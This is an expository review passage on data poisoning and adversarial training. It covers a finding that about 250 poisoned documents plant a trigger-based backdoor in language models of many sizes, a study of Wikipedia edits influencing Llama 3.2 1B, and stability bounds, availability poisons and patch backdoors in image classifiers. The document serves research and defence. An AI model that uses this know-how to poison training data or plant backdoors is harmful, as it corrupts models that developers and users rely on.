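Attackers have had more success with language models by adding documents that openly demonstrate the behaviour they want. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used such documents to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. They found that the number of documents needed stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow. About 250 were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If this pattern holds, attackers need to control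 a smaller share of the data as training sets grow, so a larger training set gives less protection than one might expect. The researchers added new documents instead of slightly changing existing ones, so we can't infer from their result how many small edits an attacker would need.

People also edit training data openly and for ordinary reasons. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that adds sourced material on animal welfare. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 118 of the edited passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then used the MAGIC method to estimate how much each passage affected the model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the group in each of five random training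 orders. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten did, which is what chance would give.

In a separate test, a model fine-tuned only on the group's passages predicted animal-welfare text better than one fine-tuned only on the random passages. Their perplexities, which are higher when a model predicts a text worse, were 8.4 and 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model. Brazilek and colleagues call the test text "held-out" in their summary, but their description of the method suggests that they tested each model on the passages it had trained on, which would make some improvement almost certain.

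The study gives good evidence that text about animal welfare affects predictions about animal welfare. Its claim that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle the subject is harder to support. The group's passages made up half of the fine-tuning data in the influence test, whereas 125 edits would be a tiny part of the text used to train a commercial model. The random passages were about other subjects, so the comparison can't show whether this group's edits had a different effect from any other writing on animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they measured how well the model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells its users. One of the three authors belongs to the group whose edits they studied.

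## How adversarial training affects dependence on individual training examples

How much an attacker gains by editing a few training images depends on how heavily the trained network relies on individual images. Adversarial training seems to increase this reliance in one respect, by making the network's robustness on a training image depend more on having trained on that image. The main evidence is a failure called robust overfitting.

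### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train until they fit every training image without getting worse on new ones. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, reported that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls. The final network therefore withstands fewer attacks on new images than an earlier version did.

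Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, reproduced robust overfitting with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They trained for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy began to fall around epoch 100, at the first cut. On ImageNet, they trained an already adversarially trained network for 50 more epochs and again saw robust overfitting.

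These networks withstand PGD on their training images, unlike a network that has collapsed under one-step training, but what they learn stops generalizing to other images.

### What the gap between training and test loss measures

Suppose we train a network on n images, one of which is z, and then train another with a fresh image from the same source in place of z. To the second network, z is just another test image. Its loss on z is therefore, on average, the test loss, while the first network's loss on z is on average the training loss. Averaging over random training sets and over the choice of z gives

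test loss − training loss = average rise in the loss on z when a fresh example replaces z

This equation is exact, and it holds for both the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss under attack. It is a step in the standard proof that stable algorithms generalise, which Xiao and colleagues reproduce. The same argument works for accuracy. If a network withstands attacks on 90% of its training images and 50% of test images, replacing a training image lowers the network's chance of withstanding an attack on the removed image by 40 percentage points on average. So when robust overfitting widens the gap, the network is becoming more dependent on individual training images.

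The equation, though, covers only an example's effect on the network's loss on that same example. Koh and Liang edited training images to change predictions on other images, and we can't infer from a wide gap whether this has become easier.

Uniform stability is stricter and covers other images too. A training algorithm is uniformly stable with constant c if replacing any one example, in any training set, changes the expected loss on any input by at most c, where the expectation is over the algorithm's randomness, such as the order of the batches. An average change can't exceed the largest possible change, so the gap between test and training loss is at most c. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same parameters has c = 0 and no gap, but it learns nothing. An algorithm that only recognises the training images it has stored has a large c and a large gap.

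Uniform stability implies a small average gap between training and test error, but one can't infer uniform stability from good test results, because the average gap can be small even when a few examples have enormous effects.

### Why ordinary training is stable

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, found a value of c for ordinary training by comparing two runs on training sets that differ in one example. Suppose the loss is convex, the learning rate η is small enough, and both runs draw their examples in the same order, so that at most steps they draw the same example. If the loss is also smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the parameters move, a step on the same example can't move the two runs' parameters further apart.

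About one step in n uses the example that differs. Let L be the largest possible size of the parameter gradient (a number here, not the loss function). Each run then moves by at most η·L, so the distance between them grows by at most 2·η·L. Adding this up over training, and multiplying by L once more to turn a distance between parameters into a difference in loss, gives

gap ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of the step sizes)

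With a large training set this is small unless training goes on for a very long time.

### Why adversarial training loses this guarantee

The worst-case loss isn't smooth, even when the ordinary loss is, because the worst perturbation can jump as the parameters change. For example, suppose a classifier has one weight w, and a training example has input 0, label +1 and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1. The attacker lowers the input to −0.1 if w is positive and raises it to 0.1 if w is negative. The worst-case loss is then log(1 + exp(0.1 · |w|)), which has a corner at w = 0.

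Suppose two training runs have reached w = 0.001 and w = −0.001. Their gradients are about 0.05 and −0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the first run to −0.004 and the second to 0.004. Both runs used the same training example, yet the distance between them grew from 0.002 to 0.008. In ordinary training the gradient on this example would be zero, so the distance wouldn't change.

There is a limit to how much harm such a jump can do. Any two allowed perturbations of the same image differ by at most 2ε. Let L_z be the largest possible size of the mixed derivative, the rate at which an example's parameter gradient changes with its input. The gradients at the two perturbations then differ by at most 2·L_z·ε, apart from the gradual change that smoothness already allows. A step on a shared example can therefore add up to η · 2·L_z·ε to the distance between the runs. Xiao and colleagues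 add this to every step, which gives

gap ≤ L · (2·L_z·ε + 2L/n) · (sum of the step sizes)

Setting ε = 0 gives the bound for ordinary training. The mixed derivative also appears in the influence formula for altered training inputs, so it limits both the effect of deliberately editing a training input and the extra instability of adversarial training.

If L = L_z = 1, ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, then 2·L_z·ε is about 0.063 and 2L/n is 0.00004, so the first term is about 1,570 times the second. Ten times as many training images would shrink the second term tenfold and leave the first unchanged.

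### How much the bound proves

An upper bound limits how unstable adversarial training could be, but it can't show that adversarial training is unstable. With the same constants, a learning rate of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the bound on the gap is about 6.3. A classifier that guesses among ten labels has a loss of 2.3, so the bound rules out almost nothing. L and L_z are also maxima over all inputs and parameter values. A network that ends up insensitive to its inputs may have a mixed derivative much smaller than L_z at its learned solution, and the bound would not reflect that.

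A lower bound would be stronger evidence, and Xiao and colleagues do give one, for a function built for the purpose. In their construction, one training set consists entirely of identical examples. The parameters start at a flat spot and never move. The other training set contains one different example, which nudges many parameters slightly, just past a corner in the loss. From then on, each step on an ordinary example pushes one more parameter by a full step. The pushes are at right angles to each other, so after T steps the distance between the two runs is at least proportional to

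2·L_z·ε · η · √T

A single odd example has changed the path of training, and adding more ordinary examples doesn't prevent this. So no analysis that uses only the properties Xiao and colleagues assume could remove the extra term. Neural networks may not behave this way, because the function isn't the loss of a network under attack. The result also concerns the distance between parameters, and two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions.

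Earlier analyses gave different answers. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2021) assumed in effect that each image has a single worst perturbation that moves smoothly with the parameters. This assumption removes the extra term, but deep networks don't satisfy it. *On the algorithmic stability of adversarial training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) used a general bound for losses with corners, in which the extra distance grows with η·L·√T and doesn't depend on ε. Xiao and colleagues object that this bound can't explain why the gap shrinks to its ordinary size as ε approaches zero.

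They are right about small ε, but the older bound is tighter for long training runs because √T grows more slowly than T. With the constants above and ignoring fixed factors, the older bound becomes smaller after about 250 steps, which is less than one pass through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. Both bounds hold for convex losses, so the true value cannot exceed the smaller one.

Neural networks don't have convex losses. For the non-convex case, Xiao and colleagues assume that the loss has a fixed maximum and that the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far. When n is large, the bound is then roughly

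2 · L · L_z · ε · T / L_θ

where L_θ limits how fast the gradient of the ordinary loss changes with the parameters. Again there is a term that grows with training time and doesn't shrink with more data. But few people train with such a schedule, since the learning rate at step 10,000 would be a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. The analysis also needs a smooth ordinary loss, and rectified linear units have corners of their own.

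At the other extreme, if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, each step pulls the two runs back together and the bound stops growing with training time. Robust overfitting would disappear, though the bound would still include a term proportional to ε.

### Gaps in practice

Xiao and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy fell faster when the budget was larger, consistent with the bound. The rate of decline was close to proportional to T for small budgets and closer to √T for large ones.

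They don't explain this difference, but one would expect it if the gap followed the smaller of the two bounds. That minimum grows with T at first and with √T later, and the switch comes sooner when ε is larger. This explanation is only suggestive, because both bounds assume convexity and the constants for these networks are unknown.

These experiments measured accuracy, which by the equation above captures the average effect of an image on the network's performance on that image. None of them replaced a training example and retrained the network, and they don't test uniform stability. They also don't include repeated runs to show how much the curves vary.

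Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, tested the prediction in a convex setting, where the theory should apply. In diffusion training, several computers train on their own data and repeatedly average their parameters with their neighbours'. The paper's bound has the same form as Xiao and colleagues', with n replaced by the total number of examples on all the computers. Hosseini and colleagues ran logistic regression on ten simulated computers, each with ten examples of 200 input values, and flipped 10% of the labels. The gap between training and test loss under attack grew with both ε and the number of steps. It was smaller when all the computers exchanged parameters with one another than when each worked alone.

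This result confirms the trend but doesn't support the explanation. The attacks were limited in Euclidean norm, and in logistic regression the worst such perturbation points along the weight vector. Its direction changes smoothly with the weights, except where they are all zero, so jumps in the worst perturbation can hardly explain why the gap grew in this experiment. Something else about adversarial training must widen the gap, and it may do so in deep networks too.

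### Stopping early and averaging the parameters

If instability accumulates with every step, the obvious remedy is to take fewer steps. Stopping too soon leaves the training loss high, so Xiao and colleagues add the two errors together for the convex case and look for the best stopping time. With D as the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, it is

T = D / (η · √(2·L·L_z·ε + 2L²/n))

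With the constants used above, adversarial training should stop about 40 times sooner than ordinary training. Nobody knows D in advance, so developers can't use this calculation to decide when to stop. They can instead attack a held-out set of images during training and keep the version of the network that does best. Rice and colleagues had already found that early stopping is important for adversarial training.

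Weight averaging, another remedy that people used before there was a theory for it, replaces the final parameters with an average of the parameters from many points in training. If the distance between two runs grows steadily from zero, the distance between their averages is about half the final distance. Xiao and colleagues prove that averaging halves the bound on the gap in the convex case without raising their bound on the training error. However, the bound on the gap still has a term with ε that doesn't shrink with more data.

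Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, designed an algorithm to remove that term. It uses the Moreau envelope, a standard way of smoothing a function with corners, and works with two copies of the parameters:

1. Train one copy, w, adversarially for a number of steps, with an added penalty of (p/2) times its squared distance from the other copy, u.
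2. Move u part of the way towards w.
3. Repeat, and keep u at the end.

The penalty doesn't change which parameters are best overall, because it is zero when the two copies agree. But if p is large enough, it makes the problem in step 1 bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. In the convex case, replacing one training example moves that point by at most 2L/(p·n), whether or not the loss has corners. The lowest achievable loss is a smooth function of u, so the argument for ordinary training applies to step 2. The resulting bound on the gap is proportional to 1/n and does not depend on ε.

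The proof requires step 1 to end within a distance of order 1/(p·n) of the lowest point, which would be hard to verify for a deep network. The theory covers non-convex losses only if their negative curvature is limited.

The effect is clearest in a small experiment without an attacker. Xiao and colleagues fitted a point to samples from a ten-dimensional bell curve, using the sum of absolute differences as the loss, which has many corners. As the number of samples grew from 10 to 100,000, the gap approached zero under the new algorithm but not under ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

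On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the algorithm stopped robust test accuracy from falling late in training. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The extra data are originally unlabeled images that another model labeled.

| Training algorithm and data | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Moreau-envelope algorithm | 51.66% | 55.23% |
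| Stochastic gradient descent, extra data | 58.41% | 59.45% |
| Moreau-envelope algorithm, extra data | 59.14% | 62.76% |

The new algorithm adds just under one point to PGD training and about three to TRADES. The extra data add about 7.5 points in every case. Because the two gains are almost exactly additive, Xiao and colleagues argue that the robust gap has two separate parts: one from the corners in the loss, which a better algorithm can remove, and one from the limited size of the training set.

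The sizes of these gains fit the theory less well. With the illustrative constants, the term the algorithm removes was about 1,570 times the term more data can reduce, but in the experiment, more data helped far more than the algorithm did. The bound seems to greatly overstate how much the corners matter for real networks. Simple weight averaging achieves similar robust accuracy without the guarantee. The new algorithm closely resembles averaging, and becomes identical to it as p approaches zero, so its success may come more from averaging than from the property the proof establishes.

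### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to classify inputs under attack can take many more examples than learning to classify clean ones, even when the data are very simple. A calculation with two classes that have bell-shaped distributions shows how this can happen.

Suppose each input has 10,000 values, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and each value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier sets its weights to the average of its training inputs, after flipping the signs of those from the negative class. With a single training example, each weight is +1 plus noise that is typically five times as large. On a clean test input this noise mostly cancels, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

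An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.5 can choose the direction of each change separately, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The attack lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,000. The average score in favour of the correct label is only 10,000, so robust accuracy is practically zero. With ten training examples, averaging removes enough noise to raise robust accuracy above 99%.

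| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | close to 0% |
| 5 | above 99.9% | about 57% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | above 99% |

The noise in the weights comes entirely from the particular examples in the training set. This dependence does almost no harm on clean inputs, but an attacker who changes the input can exploit all of it. Adding training examples helps because each one then contributes less to the weights. The calculation covers only this averaging rule, and other rules may need a different number of examples.

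It could also explain why adversarial training benefits so much from extra data, such as the generated images that raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. New images would do little to close the gap if it came mainly from corners in the loss.

### How the data distribution affects the gap

Uniform stability assumes the worst possible training set, so its bounds are the same for easy and difficult data. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) instead averages over training sets drawn from a given distribution. For convex losses and a single pass through the data, its bound depends on how much gradients vary between examples and on how far the starting loss is from the best achievable loss. For non-convex losses, the bound also depends on the curvature at the starting point. A good starting point and consistent gradients should therefore make training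 more stable.

Averaging over datasets makes the rest of the bound more informative, but it doesn't remove the term proportional to ε, which is specific to adversarial training and still doesn't shrink with n. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18, even a budget of 2/255 produced a much larger gap than ordinary training, and the gap grew with the budget.

Wang and colleagues also tested data poisoned to undermine adversarial training. These attacks slightly alter every image by adding patterns that are easy to learn but absent from clean images. They added the patterns to both the training and test images of CIFAR-10, then trained adversarially. The more effective attacks narrowed the gap between training and test performance. On CIFAR-100, strengthening one attack narrowed the gap further while lowering robust test accuracy.

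A small gap is therefore not always a good sign. If every image carries the same planted pattern, a network can learn the pattern from any of them, so it depends heavily on the pattern but little on any single image.

### Memorisation

One can call a training example memorised to the extent that the network does well on it only because it was in the training set. Under this definition, the gap between training and test accuracy is the average amount of memorisation, and robust overfitting means that the network memorises more as training continues. The average does not show whether the network memorises all images a little or a few almost completely.

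Wrong or ambiguous labels force some memorisation. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, set out to connect the robust gap to Bubeck and Sellke's law about smooth fits, and in doing so prove a simple lower bound for squared error. If the labels contain noise with variance σ², no model can have a test loss below σ². Let r be the loss on clean training inputs, and suppose that no allowed perturbation changes a prediction by more than k. The training loss under attack is then at most (√r + k)², so

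robust gap ≥ σ² − (√r + k)²

With σ² = 0.25, r = 0.01 and k = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.21. A model can't infer the direction of the noise in a particular label from other examples, so it has to learn it from the example itself. Making predictions less sensitive to the input lowers k, which increases the minimum gap. But this applies to any model that fits noisy labels, however it was trained, so it doesn't explain why the gap is wider after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

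Research on privacy also provides evidence that adversarial training increases memorisation. In a membership inference attack, someone uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in its training set. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a range of perturbation budgets in both the maximum and the Euclidean norm. For each run, they calculated the ratio of its largest parameter gradients to the largest in ordinary training. Runs with a higher ratio produced more robust networks, but membership attacks on those networks were also more accurate, and the gap between training and test accuracy was wider.

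These last two results are related. Suppose a network withstands attacks on 90% of its training images and 50% of other images, and someone guesses that an image was in the training set if and only if the network withstands an attack on it. If half of the images were in the training set, the guess is right 70% of the time. A wide gap between the two rates is therefore enough to make membership inference work, and a rise in its accuracy may add little to what we already know from the gap.

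He and colleagues also give a theoretical account. The effect of replacing one example on a training step depends on the size of that example's gradient, and adversarial training makes the largest gradients larger. Enough random noise in each step partly hides this effect. They assume that the noise from drawing random batches follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Under this assumption, they derive a bound on the gap that shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

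This is compatible with the bound of Xiao and colleagues, in which one term never shrinks, because both results are upper bounds and they rest on different assumptions. He and colleagues assume noise that would blur the small differences between two training runs, which corners in the loss can magnify. Their histograms of real gradient noise do resemble a Laplace distribution, but that noise comes from choosing among a finite number of batches. Replacing an example changes the available batches, so real training doesn't hide an example as well as their theorem requires.

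He and colleagues suggest that training on worst-case inputs makes a network rely more on a small subset of its training examples. Their experiments measure only averages over many examples, so they can't show whether this happens. Testing this would require removing particular images, repeating the adversarial training, and comparing the effects with those of removing the same images from ordinary training.

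## Whether resistance to one kind of change brings resistance to the other

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, but robust overfitting suggests that it also makes the network depend more on individual training images. A defence against one kind of change can therefore have no effect on sensitivity to the other, or even increase it. A defence can also reduce both sensitivities, because they share some causes.

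### The two derivatives side by side

For a small change δ to a test input,

change in test loss ≈ (gradient of the test loss in x) · δ

For a small change δ to one training input,

change in test loss ≈ −(1/n) · g(test) · H⁻¹ M δ

The input gradient depends on the training set only through the parameters θ. The effect of a training edit also depends on the number of examples n, the curvature H of the loss over all of them, and the mixed derivative M of the edited example. Someone with only the trained network can therefore compute the input gradient but not the effect of a training edit.

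The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so M is also the rate at which the example's input gradient changes with the parameters. But a gradient can be zero while its rate of change is large. In the three-point regression, the input gradient of a point's loss is −θ(y − θx), which is zero for any point exactly on the fitted line. M is 2θx − y, which equals θx at such a point, so editing the point's input still moves the line. Flattening the loss around every training input therefore doesn't guarantee that edits to those inputs have little effect.

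### Changing one sensitivity without the other

The three points give θ = 0.786, so a prediction changes by 0.786 for each unit its own input moves. Moving the third training input changes θ at a rate of −0.194 per unit, so the prediction at x = 4 changes four times as fast, at −0.776 per unit.

Copying each point 100 times leaves the best line and the input sensitivity unchanged, but it raises the total curvature from 14 to 1,400. Moving one copy of the third point therefore changes the prediction at x = 4 at a rate of only −0.00776. To get the original effect, an attacker has to edit all 100 copies.

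The input sensitivity can also change on its own. Add 10x to every label, which gives the points (1, 11), (2, 22) and (3, 32). The slope rises to 10.786, so predictions are nearly 14 times as sensitive to their inputs. Raising the third label by 0.1 still moves the slope by 0.1 × 3/14, or 0.021, exactly as before. (This holds for edits to labels. Edits to inputs do have a larger effect on the steeper line, because the mixed derivative contains θ.)

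### Directions in which the data vary little

Both sensitivities tend to be large in directions that the training data barely cover. Suppose the labels in a linear regression contain random noise with standard deviation σ, and the inputs vary independently along perpendicular directions. Along one of these directions they have mean zero and variance s². The noise then causes an error in the fitted weight for that direction equal to

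(sum of x · noise) / (sum of x²)

The numerator has variance n·s²·σ², and the denominator is about n·s², so

variance of the weight = σ² / (n·s²)

The weight on that direction is the model's sensitivity to input changes along it. The same n·s² also limits the effect of a training edit. If the direction carries no real signal, moving one training input by δ along it changes the weight by about δ·r/(n·s²), where r is the gap between the example's label and its fitted value. The table uses n = 1,000, σ = 1, r = 1 and δ = 0.01.

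| Spread of the inputs, s | Typical error in the weight | Change in the weight after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 0.1 |

Ordinary test inputs don't reveal the problem. In the direction where s = 0.01, they typically have a component of only 0.01, so an error of 3.2 in the weight shifts their predictions by about 0.03, the same as in the direction where s = 1. An attacker can move an input much further along the s = 0.01 direction than ordinary inputs go.

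A penalty on squared weights reduces both sensitivities because it adds a constant to n·s². If the constant is 1, the typical error where s = 0.01 falls from 3.2 to 0.29, and the effect of the edit falls from 0.1 to 0.009. Both hardly change where s = 1. Sabelli found that adversarial training for least-squares regression behaves much like such a penalty, so adversarial training should reduce both sensitivities in this simple case. The penalty also suppresses any real signal in the poorly covered directions.

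More training data also helps, if the examples are new. With a hundred times as many new examples, the typical error in the weight is ten times smaller and the effect of one edit is a hundred times smaller. Adding copies of existing examples reduces only the effect of one edit, because the copies repeat the same noise.

In the extreme case, the training data don't vary at all along some direction, so they don't determine its weight. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that an attacker can use such a direction to plant a backdoor, which makes the model err whenever an input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker takes ordinary examples of one class, adds the same vector to each along the unused direction, and gives them the other label. A linear classifier that fits all the data learns to respond to the vector and still classifies clean inputs correctly.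 The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the number of clean ones, so their share of the data can be tiny. If the inputs have enough dimensions, a random vector works, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.

A backdoor combines the two kinds of change, since the attacker alters the training set and later the test input. Manoj and Blum also show that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training either exposes the poisoned examples or produces a classifier that resists the trigger. If the trigger fits within the perturbation budget, a spam message that contains it and is labelled "not spam" is within the budget of an ordinary spam message. No classifier can classify both correctly under attack, so the training loss stays high, which reveals the poisoning. This conflict does not arise when the trigger is larger than the budget.

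### Adversarial examples as poisons

Perturbations made to fool a trained network can also ruin the training of a new one. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, held it fixed, and used 250 steps of PGD to alter every training image by up to 8/255, keeping the correct labels. A new network trained on the altered images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after training on the originals. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered accuracy only to 90.52%, and the best earlier poisoning method lowered it to 19.85%.

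The new network classified 99.99% of the altered training images correctly but only 6.16% of the unaltered versions of the same images, so the original photographs had become adversarial examples for it.

Training on fixed adversarial examples with correct labels ruins a network, but adversarial training, which also uses correct labels, does not, because it keeps making new examples. If PGD adds a faint cat pattern to a dog picture and the picture then stays the same, the network can learn the pattern as a sign of a dog. In adversarial training, the attack would reverse the pattern as soon as the network began to rely on it.

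Fowl and colleagues checked this explanation by perturbing every image of a class towards the same wrong class. A network trained on dogs perturbed towards "cat" classified real cats as dogs. When they instead gave the altered images the labels that the first network assigned to them, accuracy on clean test images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. This resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues and is open to Wallace's objection that the labels pass on what the first network learned. To test that, Fowl and colleagues labelled the house-number photographs of SVHN with the first network's predictions. Training on those did not give comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the altered images seem to contribute something beyond the labels.

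On ImageNet, perturbing the training images in each class towards a fixed wrong class lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57% with changes of at most 4/255. An attack that raised the loss without targeting a particular class left accuracy at 45.07%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that this second attack pushed most images towards a few classes, which made the added patterns less useful as clues to the label.

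These attacks need control of nearly all the training data. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, a network trained on the mixture reached 88.23% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on the clean images alone (87.90%). The altered images added almost nothing, but they did not stop the network from learning from the clean ones. The attacks still suit a company that wants to publish its users' photographs without letting others train on them, which is one of the uses Fowl and colleagues have in mind. They provide little evidence about whether someone who edits one picture in 1,800 can change a chosen prediction.

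### Why adversarial training recovers clean accuracy

Adversarial training undoes most of this damage. On data poisoned with the class-to-class attack, Fowl and colleagues reached 83.01% accuracy with adversarial training, compared with 11.94% when they smoothed the images and 24.61% when they clipped the gradients and added noise to them.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, offer a short proof of why it works. Suppose an attacker moves a training image x to x′, at a distance of at most ε. Then x is also within ε of x′. The loss on x therefore can't exceed the worst loss within ε of x′, which is what adversarial training on x′ tries to reduce. Averaging over the data gives

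clean loss on the original data ≤ worst-case loss on the altered data

This holds for any classifier and any share of altered images, provided that the labels are correct and the developer's budget covers every change the attacker made.

Tao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with six attacks. The table shows the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 for five of them, at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

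| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Adversarial perturbation towards a fixed wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Perturbation that makes each image easier to classify | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One shared adversarial pattern per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
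| One shared helpful pattern per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One shared random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

The random patterns are the most surprising, because they can be made in a few seconds without a trained network. If every dog picture contains the same faint pattern, the network can learn the pattern and ignore the dog. Its accuracy on clean images then falls to the level of guessing.

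Adversarial training lowers accuracy by more than nine points when the training data is clean, so a developer who wrongly suspects poisoning loses that accuracy and gains nothing in return unless the robustness is useful for another reason.

The choice of allowed changes also matters. Researchers built a dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part is enough to tell the label. Ordinary networks used only the digit. When random digits replaced the matching ones, a VGG-16 network got 49.1% of the images right, no better than guessing between two classes. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 everywhere in the image gave 51.6%. Tao and colleagues instead let the attack change the digit completely but not the photograph, which gave 91.2% but required knowing where the misleading clue was.

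The theorem also concerns average loss. An attacker who changes the prediction for one of 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so average loss can stay low even when the attack succeeds. A model protected against the poisons in the table may therefore still be vulnerable to the targeted edits of Koh and Liang or of Witches' Brew.

### Perturbations that defeat adversarial training

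Good clean accuracy can also hide a loss of robustness. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studied "hypocritical" perturbations, which make training images easier to classify by strengthening their non-robust features.

In the earlier two-value example, the first value averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the second averages +0.1 or −0.1 with much less noise. Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 normally ignores the second value, because an attacker can reverse it. If someone shifts both values in the training data by 0.2 towards the correct class, they average 1.2 and 0.3. The attack during training then subtracts 0.2 from each, which restores the original averages of 1 and 0.1, so adversarial training produces the classifier that ordinary training would have produced on clean data. Compared with adversarial training on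 clean data, accuracy rises on clean inputs but falls from 78.8% to 7.6% under attack.

A budget of 0.3 would solve the problem in this example, because the training attack could then cancel the whole average of the second value. A budget twice the attacker's is always enough for the guarantee, because any input within ε of a clean image is within 2ε of the altered version, so the worst-case loss over the larger range covers it.

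Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by altering every training image by up to 8/255. They computed the changes with a network briefly trained to resist perturbations of 2/255, because a slightly robust network worked better than an ordinary one. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training data | Budget in adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
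|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Adversarial perturbations of Fowl and colleagues | 8/255 | 77.35% | 46.13% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

The perturbations that most harm ordinary training hardly affect robust accuracy here. Hypocritical perturbations lower it by more than 11 points but raise clean accuracy by about six, so a developer who checks only clean accuracy would think the training had gone unusually well. Hypocritical perturbations also lower robust accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

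A larger training budget restored robustness, but the developer has to choose it without knowing the attacker's budget. The attack also needs control of most of the data. With 60% of the images clean, robust accuracy under PGD was 49.20%, close to the 50.63% for entirely clean data. With only 10% clean, training on the clean images alone gave 30.65%, and adding the altered images raised this to 41.51%. Tao and colleagues count an attack as failed if the poisoned images improve on the clean ones alone, so the attack fails in that case.

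### Backdoors

Adversarial training can also make it easier to plant a backdoor. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small patch in the bottom-right corner of some training images from one target class, without changing their correct labels. The patched images made up 5% of the training data, and the patch was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The researchers then added the patch to test images from other classes and counted how often the network predicted the target class.

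| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 18.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap was even larger with fewer poisoned images. With 1% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, the gap shrank at that share, with adversarial training raising the success rate from 8.4% to 52.6% on MNIST and from 0.6% to 20.8% on ImageNet. A single-pixel patch in 5% of the CIFAR-10 images worked 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. Success rates also rose when Weng and colleagues used a training method that certifies robustness, although that method left accuracy on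 clean CIFAR-10 images at around 50%.

The proposed explanation is that adversarial training stops the network from relying on non-robust features, which makes it more dependent on strong ones. The patch is a strong feature because it changes pixels by much more than the perturbation budget allows, so the attack used during training can't erase it. An ordinary network can recognise the patched images from other clues, so it relies less on the patch.

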